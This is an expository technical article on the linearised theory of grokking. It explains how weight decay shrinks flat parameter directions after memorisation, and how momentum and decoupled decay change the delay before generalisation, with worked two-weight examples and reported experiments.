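# Linearised analysis of training dynamics near a memorised solution, and when it fails

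## Memorisation, delayed generalisation and local approximation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Normally, a network that gets better on its training examples also gets better on new ones, at least for a while. In grokking, however, the network fits the training examples early, predicts new ones badly for a long time, and then starts to predict them well without any change to the data or the training procedure.

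Linearised analysis is one way to study the delay between memorisation and generalisation. A researcher takes the parameters once the network has fitted its training data, replaces the equations of training near that point with linear ones, and solves them to forecast what further training will do. This helps because linear equations have exact solutions and the original ones mostly don't. But the parameters may move too far from that point for the linear equations to stay accurate.

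### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which is division on the numbers 0 to 96 with results that wrap around. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible equations and held out the other half for validation. Each number entered the network as an abstract symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the vectors that represent the symbols.

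Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss, which also reflects the network's confidence in its wrong answers, got worse from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it came down. If the run had been stopped at step 50,000, the network would have looked severely overfitted.

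The delay before generalisation depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the entries and found that removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data barely changed. With much larger training sets, the training and validation accuracy curves ran close together.

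Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero, improved generalisation more than any other change they tried. They used it in most runs but switched it off in the division run that produced the best-known grokking curve, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. That curve is therefore not an example of the weight-decay mechanism that linearised analysis mostly describes, and generalisation without weight decay needs a separate, nonlinear argument.

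Later work found grokking outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. A long delay can therefore arise in a model that has no internal representations to improve and for which linear equations are exact.

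### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

Write θ for the list of all parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. The training loss L(θ) measures the mismatch with the training labels. For the squared loss it is half the sum of (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² over the training examples, and the differences f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ are the residuals. The gradient ∇L lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it at each step, and weight decay shrinks the parameters at the same time:

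θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where η is the step size and λ the strength of weight decay. Most of the runs by Power and colleagues had η = 0.001 and λ = 1. At those values the decay factor alone would halve every parameter in about 700 steps, so a parameter keeps its size only if the gradient keeps pushing back. (Those runs used AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the factor 1 − ηλ but replaces the gradient with a running average, rescaled separately for each parameter.)

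The analysis below relies mainly on two matrices of derivatives. The Jacobian J has a row for each training output and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the training loss and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The zero-loss set consists of all parameter values at which the training loss, without weight decay, is exactly zero. A memorised solution lies on or near this set and predicts new data poorly. It is usually near the set rather than on it, because training with weight decay settles where a small loss gradient balances the decay, and this requires a small remaining error. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives this error for the squared loss, assuming that the Jacobian's inner products stay fixed and that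 scaling all parameters by a common factor scales the outputs by a power of that factor. Under these assumptions, some error remains in every direction in which the labels have a component, and it is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ when λ is small. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the zero-loss set is empty because the loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

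### Why there is a continuum of fitted networks

A model with two parameters, f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and label 2. It fits the example whenever a + b = 2, so the zero-loss set is a line of parameter values (a, b) that includes (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). On the new input (1, 0), these three choices predict 1, 2 and 5. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, then (5, −3) is a memorised solution and (1, 1) is the one that generalises. Weak weight decay would slowly move the parameters towards (1, 1), because it is the point on the line nearest to zero.

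The same counting applies to real networks. Each training output imposes one equation on the parameters, and when there are more parameters than equations, the solutions form surfaces instead of isolated points. Cooper (2018) proved this for networks with smooth activation functions in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. Each equation generically defines a surface with one dimension fewer than the full parameter space, and the zero-loss set is the intersection of these surfaces. With P parameters, N examples and k outputs per example, it therefore has dimension P − kN. At a point where the surfaces intersect transversally, the Hessian has kN positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero.

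The theorem may require an arbitrarily small change to the labels, doesn't cover the common ReLU activation, which has a corner, and allows the set to be empty. Cooper showed that the set is not empty for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) expected solutions to exist at much smaller widths.

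Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, counted the equations and parameters for an actual grokking run. The task was addition modulo 17, with 158 training pairs and 17 outputs for each, which makes 2,686 equations. The network had 6,528 parameters. After it had memorised the training data, all 2,686 rows of the Jacobian were independent. This left 3,842 flat directions, which change no training prediction to first order. The directions at right angles to these are the fit directions.

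Kim then took 120 unseen pairs, with 2,040 outputs in total, and found that moving along the flat directions could adjust each output independently. At this point in training, the fitted examples therefore placed no first-order restriction on the network's predictions for those pairs. Flat directions that change predictions on new data are population-visible, and Kim calls their span the grokking subspace.

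### Three things called linearisation

Linearisation starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function g near a point w₀ by its tangent line, g(w₀) + g′(w₀)(w − w₀). For g(w) = w² and w₀ = 1, the tangent line is 1 + 2(w − 1). At w = 1.1 it gives 1.2, and the true value is 1.21, so the error is 0.01. At w = 2, ten times as far from w₀, it gives 3 and the true value is 4, so the error is a hundred times larger.

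Papers on training apply this idea in different places, and it is easy to take one for another.

Expanding the outputs to first order around θ₀ replaces the network with the tangent model, f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀), where J(x) is the row of parameter derivatives for input x. The model is linear in the parameters, though usually still a complicated function of x. It applies to any input, so it yields predictions on new data as well as on the training set.

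Expanding the loss gradient to first order around θ₀ gives ∇L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ₀) + H(θ − θ₀), where H is the Hessian of the loss at θ₀. This turns the update rule into a linear recurrence that describes how the parameters move. To find how that movement changes predictions on new data, one must also expand the outputs.

A one-parameter network shows how the two differ. Let f(w) = w² with label 1, so the loss is ½(w² − 1)². Around w₀ = 2, the gradient of the tangent model's loss is 12 + 16(w − 2), while direct expansion of the true gradient gives 12 + 22(w − 2). The missing 6 is the residual, 3, times the second derivative of the output, 2. Around the fitted point w₀ = 1 the residual is zero and both routes give 4(w − 1). In general, for the squared loss,

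H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ₀) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ; θ₀),

and the tangent model keeps only the first term.

The two expansions differ by a term proportional to the residuals, which are tiny at a memorised solution. Neglecting this term is mostly harmless in the fit directions. In the flat directions, however, JᵀJ contributes nothing, and the only other force is weight decay, of strength λ. Weight decay leaves residuals proportional to λ, so the neglected term can be as large as the effect under study.

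**Expanding around the random initialisation.** The best-known theory of linearised networks uses an expansion around the parameters at the start of training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the matrix JJᵀ, whose entries measure how far a training step on one example shifts the output on another. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, this kernel stops depending on the random initial parameters and stays constant throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network behaves like its tangent model at initialisation, whose training curves have a closed form. They also found good agreement at practical widths.

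Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, pointed out that the true path and the linearised path always stay close at first. They used the term lazy training for the less expected case where the paths stay close until training stops. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition for lazy training is that the residual times the size of the outputs' second derivatives is much smaller than the square of the size of their first derivatives.

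In grokking, the linear expansion around the initial parameters typically fails in the late phase. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the network first fits the data with roughly its initial kernel and generalises later through feature learning, a change in its internal representations that also changes the Jacobian. A kernel fixed at initialisation can therefore describe the memorisation but not the later generalisation.

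One remedy is to linearise the network later in training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers normally up to a chosen point, then linearised them for the rest of training. Within three or four passes through the data, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of 3. By 15–45% of the way through training, a network linearised at that point performed as well as the fully trained one.

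Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, expand at the moment of memorisation and explicitly distinguish this from using the kernel at initialisation. They argue that useful features have already formed by then. Evidence from arithmetic tasks mostly suggests otherwise. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, examined a transformer learning modular addition that had perfect training accuracy and 10% validation accuracy at step 1,000. The orderly arrangement of its number symbols emerged only along with generalisation, which was complete by step 20,000. Pracher and colleagues likewise found that task-related structure kept building up in the kernel after training accuracy had saturated. In Kim's run, the population-visible flat directions were computed once at step 2,000 and then held fixed, and the component along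 them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim attributes the mismatch to rotation of the Jacobian. This was a single run of one small network, but it directly tests whether the Jacobian can be treated as fixed.

Satisfying the condition for lazy training does not ensure that the linearisation stays accurate after memorisation, even though the residual in that condition is nearly zero at a memorised solution. The condition limits the movement caused by fitting errors, but after memorisation weight decay moves the parameters, and it can move them a long way. In the main transformer setting of Truong and colleagues, the squared norm V (the sum of the squares of all parameters) ended at about 4% of its value at memorisation.

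### What can one compute at the moment of memorisation?

Suppose we pause training just after the network has fitted its data. We know η and λ, and we can measure the parameters, their squared norm, the loss gradient and the Jacobian. With some unlabelled new inputs, we can also find which flat directions are population-visible. The practical question is how well this information predicts which directions the parameters will keep moving in, how fast they will move, and how many steps will pass before the network generalises. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives reason to expect, in outline, a fast fit followed by a slow drift along the zero-loss set, but a forecast also needs numerical estimates of the drift and the time to generalisation.

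The analysis also needs to define when memorisation and generalisation occur. Truong and colleagues date memorisation from the first step with 99% training accuracy and grokking from the first step with 99% validation accuracy, and they define the grokking delay as the number of steps between them. The delay depends on the thresholds chosen. Kim's network fitted its training data at about step 400, then passed 50% test accuracy near step 7,000 and 90% near step 10,500, so using the 90% threshold instead of the 50% one lengthens the delay by about half. Linear equations forecast smooth quantities such as parameters and outputs, but accuracy rises only when the correct answer's score overtakes that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Kim leaves open how to get from a forecast of those smooth quantities to a forecast of accuracy.

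Some of the inputs may not be measurable at memorisation. Truong and colleagues' formula uses the squared norm at which validation accuracy rises, a value they had to take from earlier runs that had already grokked. It is also unsettled whether the norm drives generalisation or only falls alongside it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear.

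## The linearised equations of motion after memorisation

After a network has fitted its training data, weight decay keeps changing its parameters. On the zero-loss set the loss gradient is zero, so the update rule reduces to θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t), which shrinks every parameter. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* to prove that no memorised solution is stationary under weight decay. A stationary point must satisfy ∇L(θ) + λθ = 0, which requires θ = 0 when the gradient is zero. The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on the solution predicting new data badly, so it applies equally to a zero-loss solution that generalises perfectly. Such a solution may hardly move, though, and explaining why requires knowing which directions of movement increase the loss.

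### The Hessian at a zero-loss point

For a vector of residuals r with Jacobian J, the squared loss is L = ½‖r‖² and its gradient is ∇L = Jᵀr. At a zero-loss point, every residual is zero, so the residual term in the Hessian vanishes and H = JᵀJ exactly.

(Conventions differ here. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, leaves out the ½, obtains 2JᵀJ, and adds a penalty of λ‖θ‖² to the loss. Both forces double, so λ keeps its meaning and only the step size changes, by a factor of 2.)

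It follows that vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖² for any unit vector v, so the curvature of the loss along v equals the squared speed at which the training outputs change as the parameters move along v. The curvature is therefore zero exactly when moving along v leaves every training output unchanged to first order, which is the definition of a flat direction.

H is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors uⱼ with eigenvalues hⱼ ≥ 0. The eigenvectors with hⱼ > 0 span the fit directions, and those with hⱼ = 0 span the flat ones. The positive eigenvalues of JᵀJ are also the positive eigenvalues of the kernel JJᵀ, so their number equals the number of linearly independent rows of the Jacobian J.

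Musat proves that the flat directions at a zero-loss point are exactly the directions tangent to the zero-loss set if the rows of J are independent there. Without independence, a flat direction may not be tangent to the set. For the network f = w₁w₂ with label 0, the zero-loss set is the two axes. At the origin J is zero, so every direction is flat, but a step along the diagonal leaves the set.

### Two rates of motion

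Let θ* be a zero-loss point and replace the gradient near it with H(θ − θ*). Write aⱼ for the coordinate of θ along uⱼ, and aⱼ* for that of θ*. The update rule then separates into one equation per eigenvector:

aⱼ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ − ηhⱼ)aⱼ(t) + ηhⱼaⱼ*.

In a fit direction, the coordinate converges to aⱼ*hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ), slightly closer to zero than aⱼ*, the value that fits the data. At each step, its distance from this limit is multiplied by 1 − η(hⱼ + λ), which lies between 0 and 1 if η is small enough. In a flat direction, hⱼ is zero, so the target aⱼ* drops out of the equation and the coordinate decays towards zero, multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step.

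When steps are small, it is easier to work in continuous time, with each step lasting η. The update rule becomes dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ. Fit directions relax at rate hⱼ + λ, and flat directions shrink at rate λ. With hⱼ = 1 and λ = 0.001, fit directions relax in a time of about 1 and flat directions shrink in about 1,000. Momentum changes how many steps these times correspond to, but the dynamics still separate along the same eigenvectors.

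The two groups are well separated only if no positive hⱼ is close to λ. A direction with hⱼ = λ is a fit direction but relaxes only twice as fast as a flat one.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, the linearised equations are exact. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, and find the same two factors, with h an eigenvalue of JᵀJ/n because their loss is averaged over n examples. They explain grokking by the gap between the two factors. While the model fits its data, the component of θ in the flat directions hardly moves from its random initial value, so it still causes error on new inputs when the training error is already small.

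In a neural network, the flat directions change as the parameters move. The gradient ∇L = J(θ)ᵀr is orthogonal to directions that are flat at the current θ, but it can have a component along directions that were flat at θ*. The linear equations neglect this component, which grows with the residual times the change in the Jacobian and can become as large as the weight decay term.

### Learning addition from one example

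Musat illustrates the two phases by training the two-parameter model introduced earlier with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The model has to learn x₁ + x₂ from the single example (1, 1) with target 2, and its weights (w₁, w₂) start at (−1, 1). The training loss became very low in about ten steps, while the test loss took a few hundred. Smaller λ gave a lower training loss and a longer delay before the test loss fell.

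The whole run can be worked out by hand. Take the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The Jacobian is the row (1, 1), so the fit direction is the diagonal (1, 1), with h = 2, and the flat direction is (−1, 1). It is convenient to follow the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₂ − w₁, which start at 0 and 2. The update rule gives

s(t+1) = 0.799 s(t) + 0.4 and d(t+1) = 0.999 d(t).

The sum of the weights approaches 0.4/0.201 ≈ 1.990, and its distance from that value drops by a fifth at each step. The squared training error is below 0.02 after 13 steps. After 30 steps the weights are (0.02, 1.96), close to the zero-loss point (0, 2), and the difference between them has fallen only from 2 to 1.94.

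Now suppose the test inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The expected squared test error is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², which equals ½(s − 2)² + ½d². At (0, 2) this is 2. From there on the first term is negligible and the error is very nearly

2 × 0.999²ᵗ.

It reaches 0.02 when 0.999²ᵗ = 0.01, which gives t = ln(100)/(2 × 0.0010005) ≈ 2,300. By then the weights have drifted from (0, 2) almost to (1, 1). With a threshold of 0.02 for both errors, the model fits its example at step 13 and generalises at about step 2,300. Dividing λ by ten would leave the first time almost unchanged and multiply the second by about ten.

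### The balance between gradient and weight decay

After the fast phase, the coordinates in the fit directions have stopped moving although weight decay still pulls on them. The loss gradient must therefore cancel the pull. Split θ into its fit part and its flat part, the projections onto the two groups of directions. In the fit directions the gradient settles at −λθ_fit, and in the flat directions it is zero. Only the flat part is left to move:

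dθ/dt = −λθ_flat.

The squared norm V = ‖θ‖² changes at the rate 2θ·dθ/dt, and since the fit and flat parts are perpendicular,

dV/dt = −2λ‖θ_flat‖².

For a linear model in discrete time, each step lowers V by (2ηλ − η²λ²)‖θ_flat‖² once the fit directions have settled.

The gradient is tiny after memorisation, but it cannot be dropped from the equations. Both it and weight decay are of order λ, and they cancel in the fit directions, so V stops shrinking at ‖θ_fit‖². Without the gradient, the equation would be dV/dt = −2λV, which wrongly predicts that V shrinks to zero and the training fit is lost.

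In the two-weight example, V is 4 at (0, 2), and half of it lies in the flat direction. V therefore starts to shrink at the rate 2λ × 2 = 4λ, which is λV, or half the rate that −2λV would give. The −2λV estimate soon becomes less accurate. If all of V shrank at rate 2λ, it would fall from 4 to 2, its value at (1, 1), in about 350 steps. After that many steps, V is still close to 3 and the test error has only halved, from 2 to 1.

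How much this matters depends on the share of V that lies in flat directions. One of the regressions by Xu and colleagues has 1,000 parameters, 100 examples, initial parameters of variance 1 and a true parameter vector of length 1. Flat directions initially contribute about 900 to V, and once the model has fitted its data, the other directions contribute at most 1 (up to a small correction from weight decay). In this regression, −2λV is therefore an excellent approximation until V falls to a few units.

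The escape theorem of Truong and colleagues assumes that the gradient is zero throughout the zero-loss set. Apart from a noise term, it bounds the new value of V by (1 − ηλ)V at every step in the memorisation region. A single step that starts exactly on the set satisfies this bound, but it also moves the parameters off the set. After a time of order 1/h, the gradient has grown enough to offset weight decay in the fit part. From then on, for small steps, the bound holds only while the flat part makes up at least half of V. In the example above, that condition fails almost as soon as the data are fitted. In their later paper on first-passage prediction, Truong and colleagues write the recursion for V exactly, including its dependence on the product θ·∇L, and then bound that product by assuming small gradients. Once the gradient balances weight decay in the fit part, the product is −λ‖θ_fit‖².

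The balance also explains the small error that remains on the training data. Along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue h, a linear model leaves a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the label unfitted, which is 1% for h = 99λ and one half for h = λ. Pracher and colleagues derive a formula for networks with Dλ in place of λ, where D is the power with which the outputs scale with the weights (2 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms). The relative errors are largest for the parts of the task that the current features represent weakly. In a nonlinear network, these errors produce the remaining force that can change the kernel.

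Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, observed a similar balance in individual neurons. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on addition modulo 31. When the network first fitted its training set, the first layer's outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over its neurons (a score of 0.997, where 1 is perfectly even). By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the score had dropped to between 0.59 and 0.67, and in the end about 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused. Neurons faded when their gradients were small compared with the decay. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, nearly the whole layer stayed in use. They passed the decay term through the Adam optimiser together with the gradient, so the exact balance differs from the one derived here. The intervention still shows that the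 gradient keeps the surviving weights from decaying.

Musat tested the direction of the drift more directly, in five small networks trained on addition modulo 11. Musat repeatedly estimated the nearest zero-loss point by running gradient descent from the current parameters without weight decay, then projected −θ onto the flat directions at that point to predict the direction of motion. Musat compared this prediction with the actual change in the parameters over ten steps, and the two agreed best during the period of delayed generalisation. Because Musat recomputed the Jacobian each time, the agreement supports dθ/dt = −λθ_flat as a description of the motion at each moment, but it doesn't show that one could forecast the rest of the run from a Jacobian measured once, at memorisation.

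### Three reference points

Grokking involves at least three solutions, though people often refer to just "the solution" when discussing it. Kim distinguishes them explicitly, and each has definite coordinates in the two-weight example.

| Reference point | Training loss | Flat part of θ | Two-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator reached first | 0 | Left over from initialisation | (0, 2) |
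| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Regularised equilibrium | Small, of order λ² | 0 | (0.995, 0.995) |

An interpolator is any point of the zero-loss set. Without weight decay, training would end at the first interpolator it reaches. In a linear model, this is the zero-loss point nearest to the initial parameters, since gradient descent moves only in the fit directions. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one nearest to the origin. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient descent without weight decay would also reach this point if it started from zero. In the example, training from (0, 0) moves straight along the diagonal to (1, 1), with no delay.

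The regularised equilibrium minimises L + (λ/2)‖θ‖². In a linear model, it approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ goes to zero. With a small λ, training therefore passes close to the first interpolator and ends close to the minimum-norm one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* describes the difference in terms of the order of limits. The example ends at (1, 1) if training time goes to infinity before λ goes to zero, and at (0, 2) if λ goes to zero first.

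The choice of expansion point affects the rates for a network but not for a linear model, whose Jacobian is the same everywhere. The identity H = JᵀJ holds at either interpolator but not at the regularised equilibrium, where residuals of order λ remain. The proof that memorised solutions are not stationary applies at any zero-loss point other than the origin. A forecast made at the moment of memorisation has to expand around the first interpolator, or a point close to it, because training has not yet reached the second interpolator or the equilibrium.

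Kim, by contrast, measures displacements from the regularised equilibrium, both in the exact theory for linear models and in its local extension to networks. For a network, this assumes that the equilibrium is close enough to the current parameters for one linearisation to cover both. The slow flow in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* starts at the first interpolator and recomputes the flat directions at every point along its path, so it can also follow a curved zero-loss set. In the limit of vanishing λ, it obeys dθ/dt = −λθ_flat, and the identity for V still holds.

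### Which flat directions affect predictions

Weight decay shrinks all flat directions at the same rate, whether or not they affect the network's predictions. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged on every input. Kim therefore further divides the flat directions by their effect on predictions over the population, meaning the full distribution of inputs. A flat direction is population-invisible if moving along it changes no prediction to first order, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. The population-visible flat directions are those orthogonal to all the invisible ones within the flat space.

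When the training inputs are random draws from the population, every invisible direction is also flat, with probability one. The parameter space then splits into three perpendicular parts: fit directions, visible flat directions and invisible directions. The right angles are a choice, because adding an invisible direction to a visible one changes no prediction. A change of coordinates in parameter space would pick different representatives. The distinction itself doesn't depend on coordinates, as long as directions that differ only by an invisible one count as the same.

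Kim built a linear model in which all three parts can be computed. It has 60 parameters, but its outputs depend on only 20 combinations of them, and eight training examples fix eight of those. This leaves 12 visible flat directions and 40 invisible ones. After the model had fitted its data, Kim moved the parameters by one unit in each part in turn:

- A move in a fit direction changed predictions on both the training inputs and the population.
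- A move in a visible flat direction changed predictions only on the population.
- A move in an invisible direction changed neither, up to rounding error.

During training, the visible and invisible parts shrank at the same rate, to six significant figures.

This limits what we can learn about generalisation from V. Kim drew all 60 initial parameters from the same distribution, so on average 40/52 of the flat part's squared length was invisible. Most of the later fall in V thus had no effect on any prediction. Even when no direction is invisible, V alone is a poor measure of generalisation. In the two-weight example, V is 2 at the starting point (−1, 1), rises to almost 3.9 as the model fits its training example, and returns to about 2 near (1, 1). The test error is 4 at the start and almost zero at the end, though V is practically the same at both points.

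The training loss reveals even less about the slow motion. In a linear model the loss is exactly quadratic, so for a displacement δ from the regularised equilibrium θ_eq,

L(θ_eq + δ) − L(θ_eq) = ∇L(θ_eq)·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

If δ is flat, the second term is zero because Hδ = 0, and the first is zero because the gradient at equilibrium is −λθ_eq and θ_eq has no flat part. In general, only the part of δ in the fit directions contributes, and that part decays at the fast rates hⱼ + λ. The slow motion therefore has no effect at all on the training loss. In the two-weight example, the training loss stays at about 0.00005 from around step 50, while the test error falls for thousands of steps. A network can behave differently, because the residuals that balance weight decay depend on its Jacobian. If the Jacobian changes during the drift, the training loss can change slowly too, by an amount of order λ².

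These equations don't depend on the correct answers for new data, so the drift ends at the regularised equilibrium whether or not that point predicts well. Kim notes that the population loss can approach its final value from below as well as from above. Suppose the true rule in the two-weight example were 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. Training would be identical, because both rules give 2 at the training input (1, 1). But by step 30, with the weights near (0, 2), the expected squared test error would be nearly 0, and weight decay would then raise it to about 2.

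## Predicting the delay in models that can be solved exactly

If a model is linear in its parameters, its decay rates stay constant throughout training. Forecasting the delay then takes only a starting value and a threshold. Suppose the visible flat part of θ has length a₀ when the model has fitted its data, and the model counts as generalising once that length has fallen to ε. Plain gradient descent multiplies the length by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the delay is

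ln(a₀/ε) / (−ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ (1/(ηλ)) ln(a₀/ε).

For ηλ = 0.001 and a₀/ε = 10, this gives 2,300 steps, as in the two-weight example. The delay depends on a₀/ε only through its logarithm, so a rough value of the ratio is often enough. Doubling the ratio adds about 700 steps, whereas halving λ doubles the delay.

### Momentum

Many optimisers use momentum, which means that they keep a velocity v and carry a fraction β of it over to the next step. Kim analyses the heavy-ball method, with weight decay feeding into the velocity along with the loss gradient:

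v(t+1) = βv(t) − η(∇L(θ(t)) + λθ(t)), θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t+1).

With β = 0 this is the update rule used so far. In a flat direction the loss gradient is zero, and since the velocity is just the last change in the coordinate a, we can eliminate it:

a(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)a(t) − βa(t−1).

Trying a(t) = ρᵗ gives the quadratic equation ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. If ηλ is less than (1 − √β)², it has two real roots between 0 and 1. The part of the motion that belongs to the smaller root dies out quickly, and the larger root, ρ₀, sets the pace from then on. To find ρ₀ for weak decay, write ρ₀ = 1 − x. The equation becomes x² − (1 − β + ηλ)x + ηλ = 0, and to first order x = ηλ/(1 − β). The delay is therefore

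delay ≈ ((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(a₀/ε).

Momentum shortens the delay because the velocity adds up the pull of weight decay over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, and in a flat direction that pull always points the same way. With β = 0.9, the delay is ten times shorter than without momentum.

At η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the exact rate −ln ρ₀ is 0.002085 per step and the approximate rate is 0.002, so the formula overestimates the delay by about 4%. If ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², the flat coordinates oscillate as they shrink and the formula no longer applies. Kim also proves that, below this limit, every fit direction still relaxes faster than every flat one if η(h + λ) is at most (1 + √β)² for each curvature h.

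There is a second way to combine momentum with weight decay, which is to apply the decay directly to the parameters:

v(t+1) = βv(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t) + v(t+1).

This is called decoupled weight decay. The velocity now accumulates only the loss gradient, which is zero in flat directions. Any remaining velocity decays as βᵗ, after which the coordinate shrinks by 1 − ηλ per step, exactly as it would without momentum. The factor 1 − β disappears, and the delay is again (1/(ηλ)) ln(a₀/ε).

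At the settings above, Kim measured a rate of 0.0001 per step with decoupled decay and 0.002085 with coupled decay. One line of optimiser code can therefore change the delay about twentyfold at the same η, λ and β, so comparisons of published delays have to account for which type of decay each run used.

AdamW also applies weight decay outside the momentum, but it rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, which can give the update a component outside the fit directions. Even in a linear model, the flat part therefore may not simply shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, and Kim's theorems don't cover this case.

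### How the test loss approaches its final value

The delay law so far describes a length in parameter space. For a linear model with squared loss, the population loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, so the conversion is exact. Let s be the visible flat part of the slow motion at the start of the slow phase. After t more steps it is ρ₀ᵗs, and Kim shows that the population loss differs from its value at the regularised equilibrium by

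Aρ₀ᵗ + Bρ₀²ᵗ,

plus terms that vanish faster if weight decay is weak enough. The coefficient A is the product of s with the gradient of the population loss at the equilibrium. B is half the mean squared change in prediction that a displacement s causes, so it is positive unless s is zero. A can have either sign.

The gradient of the population loss at the equilibrium determines which of the two forms applies. If it has no component along the visible flat directions, A is zero for every starting point. The test loss then falls at the doubled rate ρ₀²ᵗ and comes within ε of its final value after about ((1 − β)/(2ηλ)) ln(B/ε) steps. Otherwise, A is generally not zero, and its term eventually dominates because ρ₀²ᵗ shrinks faster than ρ₀ᵗ. When A is negative, the test loss approaches its final value from below, as mentioned earlier.

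The two-weight example shows both forms. Suppose the weights of the true rule sum to 2, as the training example requires, and differ by D. Once the model has fitted the training example, the expected squared test error is very nearly ½(d − D)², where d = 2 × 0.999ᵗ is the difference between the learned weights.

For the rule x₁ + x₂, D is zero and the error falls at the doubled rate. For 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂, D is 0.5, and the error starts near 1.1, falls almost to zero around step 1,390 and then rises to 0.125. With an error threshold of 0.1, this model would generalise at about step 750 and stop generalising at about step 3,600. Training is identical for both rules, so one could not use any measurement on the training set to predict which of these will happen.

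Kim identifies one case in which A is negligible for most of the run. If the labels come from a true parameter vector that lies entirely in the fit directions, A is at most of order λ, and the doubled rate holds until ρ₀ᵗ has also shrunk to about order λ. This is a strong assumption, because it requires the true parameter vector to have no component in the directions the training data leave open, where weight decay sets all components to zero.

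### Kim's synthetic tests

Kim tested these formulas on the 60-parameter model described earlier, which has 8 fit directions, 12 visible flat directions and 40 invisible ones when trained on eight samples. A fixed matrix with orthonormal columns maps the 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs to 60 features. Every subspace and rate then has a closed form, so nothing needs to be fitted.

At η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the measured decay rate of the visible flat part agreed with −ln ρ₀ to six significant figures. When the true rule was confined to the fit directions, the test loss approached its final value at a rate of 0.004170 per step, compared with a predicted 0.004169. With a generic rule, the rate was half that, as predicted.

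Kim then varied λ from 0.0003 to 0.003, η from 0.02 to 0.1 and β from 0.5 to 0.95, for a total of 36 settings. For each, Kim counted the steps until the visible flat part had shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its length at step 1,000. All 36 counts were within 2.2% of the prediction from the exact ρ₀. The remaining difference comes from the faster motion that the formula leaves out.

In the last test, Kim multiplied the visible flat part by a factor c between 0.03 and 30 at step 3,000, long after the model had fitted its data. Kim also rescaled the velocity in those directions by the same factor, because changing the parameters alone would have set off the faster motion too. The training predictions stayed the same up to rounding error. The delay should change by ln(c)/(−ln ρ₀), or about 480 ln(c) steps, and the measured slope of the delay against ln(c) matched the predicted slope to eight significant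 figures. Multiplying the visible flat part by ten therefore adds about 1,100 steps to the delay.

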